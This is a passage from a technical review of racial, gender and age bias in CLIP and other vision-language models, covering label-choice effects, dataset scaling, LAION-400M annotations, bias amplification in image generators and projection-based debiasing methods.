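CLIP gave animal labels to Black faces far more often than to any other group's. The confidence interval for Black faces runs from 12.6% to 16.4%, and no other group reached 8%. CLIP gave crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, and Black faces ranked fourth. It gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

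The last column, which adds the other two, is almost the same for Black, White and Indian faces, so a harm rate that pooled all seven insulting labels would have hidden the worst result in the table. Calling a Black person a gorilla repeats an old racist insult and denies that the person is human. Calling a White person suspicious is wrong and could get them into trouble, but it has no comparable history.

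### The label "child" and the choice of list

Agarwal and colleagues noticed that young people received the most insulting labels of both kinds, so they added one more label, "child", and ran the test again. These are the shares with a crime or animal label before and after:

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
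| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The likely reason is that the original list had no harmless label that suited a child. Its 14 ordinary labels described men and women of various races, which fit young children poorly. CLIP had to assign one of the listed labels, so it chose the closest match, which for about a third of the children aged three to nine was an animal or crime-related label.

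Adding the label "child" did not change the model itself. CLIP scores each label separately, so a child's photograph remained just as similar to "thief" as before, but it was now labeled "child" because that label scored higher. For the same reason, the new label made almost no difference for people over 30, whose rates of insulting labels fell by at most one percentage point.

Whoever writes the list of labels therefore decides much of the outcome, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI's researchers were looking for harm and still left out a label for children in their first test. If a shop used CLIP to sort its camera images into "customer" and "suspicious person", CLIP would label some customers as suspicious. Adding "child" or "shop assistant" to the list would remove some of these errors, but only for the kinds of people the owner had thought of.

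The probability threshold for showing a label also matters. In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label above the threshold. At 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "prisoner" and "mobster" appeared for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women. A product that attaches many tags to each picture might therefore display associations that a product showing only its best guess would hide.

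A badly balanced list of labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Al Sahili and colleagues had CLIP and OpenCLIP complete the caption "photo of a … person" with flattering or unflattering adjectives about warmth towards others. The smaller CLIP model chose an unflattering one for 62% of FairFace portraits. The researchers conclude that such adjectives are a more urgent problem than crime labels because they are much more common. But if the list held only these two kinds of adjective, as their description suggests, a model choosing at random from equal numbers of each would have picked an unflattering one 50% of the time. The 62% can't be compared with how often a model chose crime labels from a list that also offered harmless ones.

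### Whether more training data helps

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenCLIP models trained on more images apply insulting labels to fewer people. They compared models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the LAION collection with models trained on 2 billion. The test images were the 597 neutral portraits of the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt. They kept OpenAI's seven insulting labels but replaced the 14 race-and-gender labels with a single harmless one, "human being".

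They tested 14 models, but this number overstates the evidence about data size. Several of the 14 are successive saved versions of one model, and only three designs were available with both amounts of data. The table gives the share of faces that two of these designs, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, labelled "criminal".

| Faces | ViT-B/32, 400 million | ViT-B/32, 2 billion | ViT-L/14, 400 million | ViT-L/14, 2 billion |
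|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5% | 79.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino men | 98.1% | 51.0% | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White men | 89.3% | 33.3% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Asian men | 88.9% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 28.8% |
| Black women | 81.5% | 8.2% | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Latina women | 16.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| White women | 9.4% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 23.3% |
| Asian women | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

With more data, the large model used the label "criminal" much more often and the small model much less. The paper's summary reports that the large model's probability of calling a Black man a criminal rose by 65% and a Latino man by 69%, while the small models' probabilities fell by 20% and 47%. These figures are percentage points. The large model called Black men criminals about six times as often as before, and Latino men about 37 times as often. The falls of 20 and 47 points are for ViT-B/32 only. For the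 third design, ViT-B/16, they were about 40 and 46 points.

The large model had already been giving most Black, Latino and White men a crime label, and the extra data mainly changed which one. Birhane and colleagues report the change in every label in a chart whose figures differ slightly from those above. For Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 points, "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. If the three crime labels are added together, as OpenAI did, the largest increases were for White women (55 points) and Latina women (41 points), many of whom the model had previously labelled "human being". For Asian men, the total fell by 50 points.

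The change for Black and Latino men still matters, because "criminal" is a stronger accusation than "suspicious person". But the summary would mislead most readers, because it sounds as if the model treated Black men decently before the dataset was enlarged.

Al Sahili and colleagues examined the same question with OpenCLIP models of two sizes, and added OpenAI's CLIP to see whether the source of the data mattered. Before any correction, the models gave these results for crime labels on FairFace:

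| Model | Training pairs | Crime labels | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 8% | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 13% | 0.23 | 5.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 6% | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 5% | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 3% | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 3% | 2.65 | 4.02 |

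In the same kind of comparison as the last two rows, Birhane and colleagues found that the share of all their faces labelled "criminal" jumped from about 8% to about 45%. Here the rate of crime labels stays at 3%. The jump therefore seems to depend on the faces, the list of labels, or both, and isn't a general effect of training on more data.

In the large model, racial skew rose with more data, from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace, and it also rose on PATA, a set of photos of people in everyday scenes. In the small model, it fell on FairFace and rose on PATA. Larger models had a higher racial skew than smaller ones in all three FairFace comparisons, but on PATA the larger CLIP model had the lower skew. The paper describes CLIP's racial skew as roughly unchanged by model size, although on FairFace it is nearly three times as high in the larger model.

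A high racial skew also needs careful reading, because it doesn't show which group fares worst. Applying the same formula to the crime column of OpenAI's table gives an average of about 4.5 over the 21 pairs of races, not far from the 5.28 that Al Sahili and colleagues found for the same size of CLIP. The average is high mostly because CLIP almost never gave East Asian faces a crime label, and the six pairs that include them contribute three quarters of the sum.

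Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data matters more than its size. The source clearly matters, but neither source is safer on both datasets. The large CLIP model gives more crime labels than its OpenCLIP counterpart on FairFace and fewer on PATA. These comparisons also don't identify what in the data is responsible. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but outsiders can examine LAION's, as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) does.

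### Animal labels and skin tone

The animal labels in OpenAI's results have not reappeared consistently. Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP gave them to 4.9% of all faces. Al Sahili and colleagues used FairFace photographs and the same size of CLIP, but report a rate that rounds to 0%. Their list must have included some harmless labels, because the crime and animal shares don't add up to 100%. They don't give the full list, however, so the harmless labels may have differed from OpenAI's.

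Birhane and colleagues also found almost no animal labels. They write in one passage that the models put the portraits in the animal classes instead of the human being class, but the scores they report there for the animal classes are close to zero. In their chart of changes, no animal label moves by more than two points for any group. The Chicago portraits are sharp and evenly lit, and they include no small children, who were among the people CLIP most often labelled as animals in OpenAI's test. This may explain why animal labels were so rare.

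*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, a Meta study by Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), reports contrary results. The researchers took 26,358 face images from videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. The people had stated their own age and gender, and the dataset also records their apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The labels were the thousand categories of ImageNet, plus "people" and "face". The researchers counted 20 categories as harmful: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". None of the labels concerned crime.

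On average, three CLIP models and BLIP-2 harmfully labelled 72.9% of the images of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2 alone, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The ratios are 3.4 and 6.6, which the paper rounds up to four to seven times as often. For the CLIP models alone, it gives a ratio of about three.

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's 4.9%, and much of the difference probably comes from the scoring rule. Hazirbas and colleagues looked at the five best-fitting labels for each image and called the result harmful if at least three of them were on the harmful list. Only two of the available labels, "people" and "face", plainly describe a human being, so even a model that ranked those two first would have to fill the other three places from a list of objects and animals. Apes and monkeys look more like people than objects do, so a model could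 rank both human labels at the top and still have its result counted as harmful.

The rule inflates the rate of harmful labels for everyone, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between dark and light skin, since it applied to both. Lighting might explain some of the gap, because cameras often expose dark skin badly. Face masks greatly reduced the harmful labels in every model, which suggests that the labels depended on the mouth and nose. For 245 people, about 4.4% of the total, the labels were harmful in every video, so a single bad frame can't explain those cases.

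The results for gender were much less consistent across models. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels to 57.5% of the images of women and 27.5% of those of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of the images of women and 45.7% of those of men. Of the differences by age, gender and skin tone, only the one for skin tone was in the same direction in every model. It also agrees with OpenAI's finding for Black faces, so that finding is the better supported of the two patterns in OpenAI's table.

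### Which group CLIP calls criminal

In OpenAI's test, CLIP gave crime labels to White faces more often than to Black faces. In the tests by Birhane and colleagues, Black faces were labeled "criminal" more often than White faces of the same gender in all three designs and with both amounts of data. Both findings can be correct because the tests differed in nearly everything that could affect the results.

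The simplest difference is in the groups pictured. The Chicago portraits show Asian, Black, Latino and White people. The later test therefore has no category for Indian or Middle Eastern faces, which ranked second and third for crime labels in OpenAI's test.

The choice of crime words matters too. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, drew up a list of 374 words, called So-B-IT, covering topics such as crime, health, work, religion and appearance. They reversed OpenAI's procedure. Instead of finding the best label for each face, they put each word into a caption and retrieved the 100 FairFace photographs that fitted it best. They also scored how strongly each word c goes with each group G:

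score(c, G) = (average similarity of c to the faces in G − average similarity of c to all other faces) / (standard deviation of the similarities over all faces)

A score of 1 means that a group's faces lie one standard deviation closer to the word than everyone else's. The researchers computed these scores for a large OpenCLIP model and found each group's highest-scoring crime word. For Middle Eastern faces it was "terrorist", with a score of 1.05. For Black faces it was "felon" (0.37), for White faces "psychopath" (0.32), for Latino faces "gang-related" (0.20) and for Indian faces "fraud". The model had learned a different criminal stereotype for each group, though most of these associations were modest. If OpenAI had put "terrorist" on its list, Middle Eastern faces might well have come first in its test.

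This method avoids the forced choice because it scores each word independently of other labels. But it can't measure how often a model would insult anyone, because a search for "terrorist" always returns 100 faces, even if none of them fits the word well. Hamidieh and colleagues also treat FairFace as evenly balanced by race, although some groups have more photographs than others and so a better chance of appearing among the 100.

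The harmless labels on the list may matter even more than the insulting ones, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. CLIP tends to leave White faces unmarked, so "a photo of a White person" often fits them no better than "a photo of a person". OpenAI's list had no plain "person" label, so the only harmless label that fitted a White man well was the one naming him as White and male. If even that label fitted weakly, an insulting one could more easily outscore it.

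Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a White man and one of an East Asian man both have a similarity of 0.250 with "suspicious person". The White man's similarity with his own race-and-gender label is 0.245, and the East Asian man's is 0.275. CLIP would label the White man a suspicious person and the East Asian man an East Asian man, even though it associates both equally with suspicion. On this account, East Asian faces received fewer insulting labels than White faces because their race labels matched more strongly.

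Several results fit this explanation. Middle Eastern faces, which CLIP leaves unmarked more often than any group except White faces, had the third-highest rate of crime labels. East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, which it almost always marks, had the lowest rates. When Birhane and colleagues replaced the race labels with "human being", the rate for White faces fell below the rate for Black faces. This last comparison is weak evidence because the models and photographs also changed.

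Indian faces don't fit this explanation at all. CLIP almost always labels them by race, so they should have received crime labels as rarely as East Asian faces did, yet nearly a quarter of them received one. The weak label for White faces is therefore at most part of the cause, and CLIP may associate Indian faces more strongly with one of the three crime words. Running OpenAI's model on the same photographs, first with the 14 race-and-gender labels and then with "person" in their place, would settle most of this.

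Birhane and colleagues warn that someone could easily reverse their results by changing the labels, the sentence around them, the harmless alternative or the model. They argue that their finding still deserves attention because they made the most ordinary choice at each step and used easy, standardised photographs. This argument gives fair support to the claim that these models readily attach crime labels to people's faces, but weaker support to any particular ranking of the groups.

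### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Most people now use vision-language models as assistants that reply in sentences and can refuse a request. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) ran the closest repetition of OpenAI's test on such models in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*. They showed 420 FairFace portraits, 30 for each combination of race and gender, to five small and medium-sized open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The models had to choose each person's occupation from a list of 31 ordinary occupations, such as "teacher" and "plumber", plus "criminal".

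The five models together chose "criminal" eight times in 2,100 answers (about 0.4%), compared with about 66 expected from random guessing. When the researchers also asked for a reason, the number fell to five. The cases skewed towards men, but they are far too few to compare races. Even so, a Qwen model gave the alarming reason that the person's turban was associated with "certain criminal subcultures or gangs".

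This rate is far below CLIP's roughly 13%, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. With 31 harmless occupations to choose from, a model seldom has to choose an insult, much as CLIP seldom gave small children insulting labels once "child" was an option. The lower rate may be due to improvements in the newer models or to the harmless labels in the list, and this study can't separate the two explanations.

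Asking models to compare faces reveals differences that labeling one face at a time may hide. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models pairs of pictures that differed only in the apparent race or gender of the face. When asked which person they would feel more comfortable approaching, the models tended to choose women. How they ranked the races varied by model. The preference for women reflects a milder form of the suspicion involved in calling someone a criminal, and that suspicion again falls more on men.

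Refusals make the newest systems harder to test. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested an image model from Google and one from OpenAI on computer-generated faces. Both models consistently refused to judge from one picture whether a person was gay or straight. Asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time. But when asked to redraw a face to look "gay" or "straight" and of a specified race, Google's model almost never refused, and OpenAI's refused 17% to 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces. A separate classifier told the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

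Datta and colleagues report that image generation can also perpetuate bias about criminality. A model that refuses to label a stranger a criminal may therefore still generate stereotyped images of criminals, which a test of labels alone would not detect.

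## LAION-400M: how far the training data explain the bias

The non-profit LAION publishes the datasets used to train OpenCLIP, so outsiders can try to trace the model's insulting labels to captions in the training data. It released the first large dataset, LAION-400M, in August 2021.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built LAION-400M from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched it for images with alt-text, the short description that a page supplies for screen readers and for when an image fails to load. The pages date from 2014 to 2021, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The team dropped image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with duplicates that had the same address and text. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each remaining image with its text and discarded every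 pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. About 413 million pairs were left.

Nobody checked LAION-400M's image-text pairs one by one. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, warned that the collection was "non-curated" and unsuitable for real products. Alt-text is also an odd source of image descriptions because many site owners write it to attract search engines, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?*.

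### Finding and labelling the people

LAION-400M has no record of who is in the pictures. Leander Girrbach and colleagues set out to add one in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION distributes web addresses instead of image files, and about 9% of the pictures were no longer available when the team downloaded the dataset in September 2022.

An object detector drew 277 million boxes around what it identified as people. The researchers set it to accept doubtful cases so that it would miss few people. One annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% correct; in 10% the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The researchers then removed every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones. This left nearly 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

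To label gender, the researchers had three vision-language models classify three million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three models agreed on about 73% of the boxes. The researchers drew most of a balanced set of 100,000 examples from these, and added some boxes on which only two models agreed because the "mixed" label was so rare. They used this set to train a small, fast classifier that could process the whole collection. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on examples held back from training, but those came from the same set, so most were easy cases on which all three models had agreed.

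Race needed an extra step. For each of seven categories, the team searched the alt-text for country names and words for the group, then took a million boxes from the matching images. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that matched the search term. This happened for 33.5% of boxes in the Black category and 2.7% in the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the small share of people whose appearance led all three models to label them Latino. Its accuracy of 87.4% measures how well it recognises people who look typically Latino in this sense, rather than Latino people in general.

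### How well people agree about race

Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. For race, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, a measure that removes the agreement chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used every label as often as before. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. This correction is needed because raw agreement can be high even when raters label at random. If two raters with two labels each called a random 90% of faces White, they would agree on 82% of the faces, but their kappa would be zero.

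If raters used the eight labels (seven races and "unclear") about equally often, p_e would be 0.125, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the two people chose the same label for about 70% of the images. The classifier's agreement with the human raters averaged 0.638, or about 68% on the same assumption. It therefore did nearly as well as a second person would, but that is a modest standard if two people disagree on about 30% of the images. Both figures may also be inflated, because the team picked the images to cover the classifier's categories evenly. Girrbach and colleagues say this is why their raters agreed more than those in other studies.

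Random labelling mistakes make groups look more alike than they are in any audit that counts by perceived race, including those that use FairFace. Suppose a model produces insults for 15% of one group's photographs and 5% of another's, the groups are of equal size, and annotators assign 15% of each group's photographs to the other group. The measured rates would be 13.5% and 6.5%, so a threefold difference would look like a twofold one. A clear gap in a FairFace audit is therefore unlikely to come from random mislabelling, and the true gap may be larger.

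Mistakes that follow a stereotype are more dangerous because they can create a false gap between groups. If annotators are more likely to label a man Middle Eastern when he stands beside a tank, the group's association with war will look stronger than it is. This is unlikely to happen in FairFace, because its tight crops show little besides the face. It could easily happen in LAION, where the pictures include more of the scene.

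The raters disagreed most about which faces were White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about which were East Asian or Southeast Asian. Comparisons within either set are therefore less reliable than, for example, a comparison between Black and East Asian faces. The Chicago Face Database avoids this problem because its categories are self-reported.

### Who is in the data, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women; the rest are mixed or unclear. The classifier left more than half of the boxes without a race label. It labelled about 28% of all boxes White, four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. White people therefore make up well over half of those with a race label. Their true share is probably higher, because in tests the classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than other people.

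Girrbach and colleagues think the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It may contribute, but six men for every five women is a mild imbalance. A default also depends on what captions leave out, and the labels cover only who appears in the images.

For crime, the team took 63 words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest", and collected the images whose alt-text contained them. They then compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset:

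| Perceived group | Change in share among crime captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appear beside crime words about three times as often as expected from their numbers. The researchers counted gender and race separately, so the table has no figures for Black men or Middle Eastern men, but men, Black people and Middle Eastern people each appear beside crime words more often than expected.

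The list of crime words includes "corruption", "prosecution" and "battery", so some of the images may show judges, victims or a telephone rather than criminals. But contrastive training makes the representations of an image and its caption more similar, whatever the person's role in the story. If the web shows Middle Eastern people mainly in news about terrorism, a model can learn to associate them with terrorism from accurate reports.

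These results agree with those for the OpenCLIP model whose strongest crime word for Middle Eastern faces was "terrorist". Girrbach and colleagues write that they also confirm OpenAI's findings, but in OpenAI's test, CLIP gave crime labels to White faces more often than to Black or Middle Eastern faces. CLIP was also trained on different data.

The team also scored the captions with VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative based on its words. Among the non-neutral captions, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. By racial group, negative captions were most common for Middle Eastern people, at 40%, and the other groups differed much less from one another. But a hate speech detector gave higher scores to captions for pictures of women than of men, and many of the highest-scoring captions came from pornography.

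### Predicting a model's bias from its data

If a model learns its stereotypes from captions, it should associate women with the words that appear mostly with women in the data. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on about 2,600 words for roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each found in at least 100 captions.

For each word c, they took the captions containing it whose images showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women, x(c). This is the bias in the data. They measured the bias in CLIP, d(c), with the same kind of score that Hamidieh and colleagues used for crime words, here comparing pictures of women with pictures of men. A positive d means that CLIP places the word closer to women. The team then looked for the straight line a + b·x(c) that came closest to d(c) across all the words, and calculated how much of the variation it captured:

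R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared differences of d(c) from its average)

For an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the pictures of men and women came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two outside datasets. For Stable Diffusion, the team replaced d(c) with the share of women among 100 generated images per word, and got an R² of 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of the model. These results are the basis for the paper's headline claim that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias.

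The 60–70% is the share of the variation in bias between words that the training data explain. It does not measure how biased the model is or how much of the bias would vanish if the data were balanced. R² can be high even when the model makes the bias much worse. For example, if the captions for three occupations show 30%, 50% and 70% women, and a generator's images show 10%, 30% and 50%, a straight line fits these numbers perfectly. R² is therefore 1, although the generator shows women 20 percentage points less often than the captions for each occupation.

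The fit also doesn't prove that the counts cause the bias. Words that often appear with women also appear with other things that often appear with women, and the model could be learning from those. The measurements aren't fully independent, because one of the assistants that helped to train the gender classifier also labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures, so any shared mistakes would raise the correlation. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a later, larger LAION collection, which the researchers assume has a similar mix. To describe the link between co-occurrences and bias, the fuller text uses "predicts", which is safer than "linearly explained", the wording in the conference record's abstract.

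The result also doesn't extend to the harms with the most worrying evidence. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. Nearly all crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned male in the data was only weakly related to how strongly it did in CLIP.

Testing whether the data cause the bias requires changing the data and retraining the model. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 150 CLIP models, each trained on a billion pairs from WebLI, another web collection. For some models, the researchers first removed the correlation between perceived gender and occupation from the data. Those models linked occupations with gender less strongly, and the effect grew with the time spent training on the balanced data. This is much better evidence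 of a cause than any correlation, but the links did not disappear. The researchers suggest that a model could still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. When they also tried to remove correlations with such proxies, the link between gender and occupation got stronger again, probably because the balancing program couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

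They also found that CLIP's general tendency to prefer "man" to "woman" for unrelated pictures depended heavily on which version of the data it was trained on last, even if that was only for the final tenth of its training. Counting what the data contain could not have revealed this effect.

### Whether image generators exaggerate their data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion makes occupations more one-sided than its training data do. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

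A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

About 25% of the training images for "engineer" showed women, compared with 10% of the generated images. The distance from an even split grew from 25 percentage points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas about 60% of the captions did. The captions also showed markedness, mentioning gender more often when it was unexpected. They stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Among the engineers whose captions gave no gender, only about 10% were women, the same share as in Stable Diffusion's images. The model had apparently learned how "engineer" is used when no gender is stated.

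Seshadri and colleagues then brought the captions and the prompts closer together in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is partly to be expected, since a generator told to draw a "female mechanic" nearly always draws a woman. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05, which is a fairer estimate and still small.

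So most of the apparent amplification comes from comparing unlike texts. Some remains, and how much depends on the prompt's wording. With both restrictions, amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt about a face and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The researchers also left out occupations that leaned one way in the data and the other way in the images. An occupation that was 60% women in the data and 20% in the images would therefore add nothing to the average, even though such a change could matter a great deal. Girrbach and colleagues found many words that appear mostly with women in LAION-400M but for which Stable Diffusion generates mainly images of men.

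The explanation changes little for users, who rarely specify a gender when they ask for an engineer and get men nine times out of ten. It does affect the remedy, because adding pictures of female engineers would help less if every caption called them "female engineers". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

Some of the bias also arises after training, from the settings that control how a generator turns noise into a picture. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing these settings can strengthen or weaken bias without retraining. One setting, guidance, compares what the model would draw with and without the prompt, then pushes the picture further towards the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested the newer generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 and found that guidance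 usually increases the share of an occupation's majority gender, and does so more when that majority is male. Without a prompt the models leaned towards women, so pushing away from that starting point favoured men. Reducing this lean cut the difference between male and female amplification from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2.

That study and *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) both take their majorities from the US workforce. If web data already exaggerate those majorities, a generator can match its training data and still exaggerate them. Amplification relative to the workforce therefore shouldn't be compared directly with amplification relative to the training data.

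### Who remains after filtering

LAION-400M was filtered using CLIP, so it isn't a plain sample of the web. Hong and colleagues studied this kind of filter on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that, unlike LAION-400M, is available unfiltered. The standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. It was more likely to discard material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries, and some of these groups were already scarce. LAION's filter works the same way and probably has similar effects, though the study didn't test it. Because of this filtering, OpenCLIP, which is meant to reproduce CLIP, also partly inherits CLIP's tendencies in matching images to text.

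Developers may then remove near-duplicates to save computing time. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, tested SemDeDup by using it to halve LAION-400M. SemDeDup clusters images by their CLIP embeddings, treats very similar images within a cluster as duplicates, and keeps one of each set. Their own variant, FairDeDup, also halves the data but uses 110 descriptions of people by age, gender, skin tone and race to choose which duplicate to keep. It picks the image that best fits the description least represented in the cluster so far.

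The researchers trained one CLIP model on the full data and one on each half. All three did almost equally well on ImageNet, with the correct label among the top five for about 90% of images. They then tested how often each model recognised people in 52 roles, mostly occupations, in FACET, a set of photographs with labels for perceived gender, age and skin tone. The table shows the gap between groups in percentage points, averaged over the roles and for the worst role:

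| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Men and women, worst | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and young, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and old, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

Ordinary deduplication widened both gender gaps and had mixed effects elsewhere. FairDeDup did better on most measures but widened the average gap between middle-aged and young people. With only one model per version of the data, differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

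To see who had been removed, Slyman and colleagues ran SemDeDup and FairDeDup on the FACET photographs. The share of people who weren't labelled as men fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. The shares of darker-skinned people and of people outside middle age fell similarly. All the drops were small, at about a percentage point or less, but they were consistent over ten repetitions.

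CLIP's embeddings may be the reason, though nobody has tested this. CLIP places women's faces closer together than men's, and East Asian and Indian faces closer together than White ones. A fixed similarity threshold would then remove more pictures of these groups as duplicates. FairDeDup can't fully avoid this problem, because it relies on CLIP both to find duplicates and to identify which people fit a description. It also balances each cluster separately, so it can do little to balance male and female dancers if CLIP has already put them into different clusters.

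## Three methods of correcting CLIP

Changing the training data means retraining the model, which few users of CLIP can afford. Many corrections therefore leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and change how it represents text. Al Sahili and colleagues compared three of these methods, Bias Prompts, Prompt Array and SANER, on the models whose insulting labels they had counted.

### Bias Prompts

In Bias Prompts, the user writes a few prompts that name the groups, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, put the embeddings of these prompts into the columns of a matrix A and compute a projector:

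P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a text embedding z by P₀ removes the part of z that lies along the columns of A and keeps the rest.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions (real ones have hundreds), one for gender, with men on the positive side, and one for everything else. A could then be the single column (1, 0), and P₀ would set the first number of every text embedding to zero. Say "a doctor" has the embedding (0.28, 0.96), a photograph of a male doctor (0.6, 0.8) and one of a female doctor (−0.6, 0.8). The text has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the man's picture and 0.60 with the woman's, so a search would rank the man's first. Projection changes the text embedding to (0, 0.96), and both similarities become 0.80.

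The projection also removes gender from texts that name it on purpose. If "a male doctor" starts at (0.6, 0.8) and "a female doctor" at (−0.6, 0.8), both end up at (0, 0.8), so a user can no longer search specifically for a female doctor.

A few prompts rarely capture the gender direction exactly. If they gave (0.96, 0.28) instead of (1, 0), the texts for the male and female doctor, which began 1.2 apart, would still be 0.34 apart after projection. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a calibration step. They take a set S of prompt pairs that differ only in the group named, and look for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ but also brings each pair together:

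minimise ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²

The solution is a formula, so the method needs no training:

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹

With λ at 1,000, the value Chuang and colleagues used for classification, the leftover distance of 0.34 would shrink to about 0.0002. They tested both steps on labelling hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender can mislead CLIP. For the group that the larger CLIP model classified worst, accuracy was 72.8% without correction, 71.1% after projection alone and 76.1% after both projection and calibration. Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%.

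### Prompt Array

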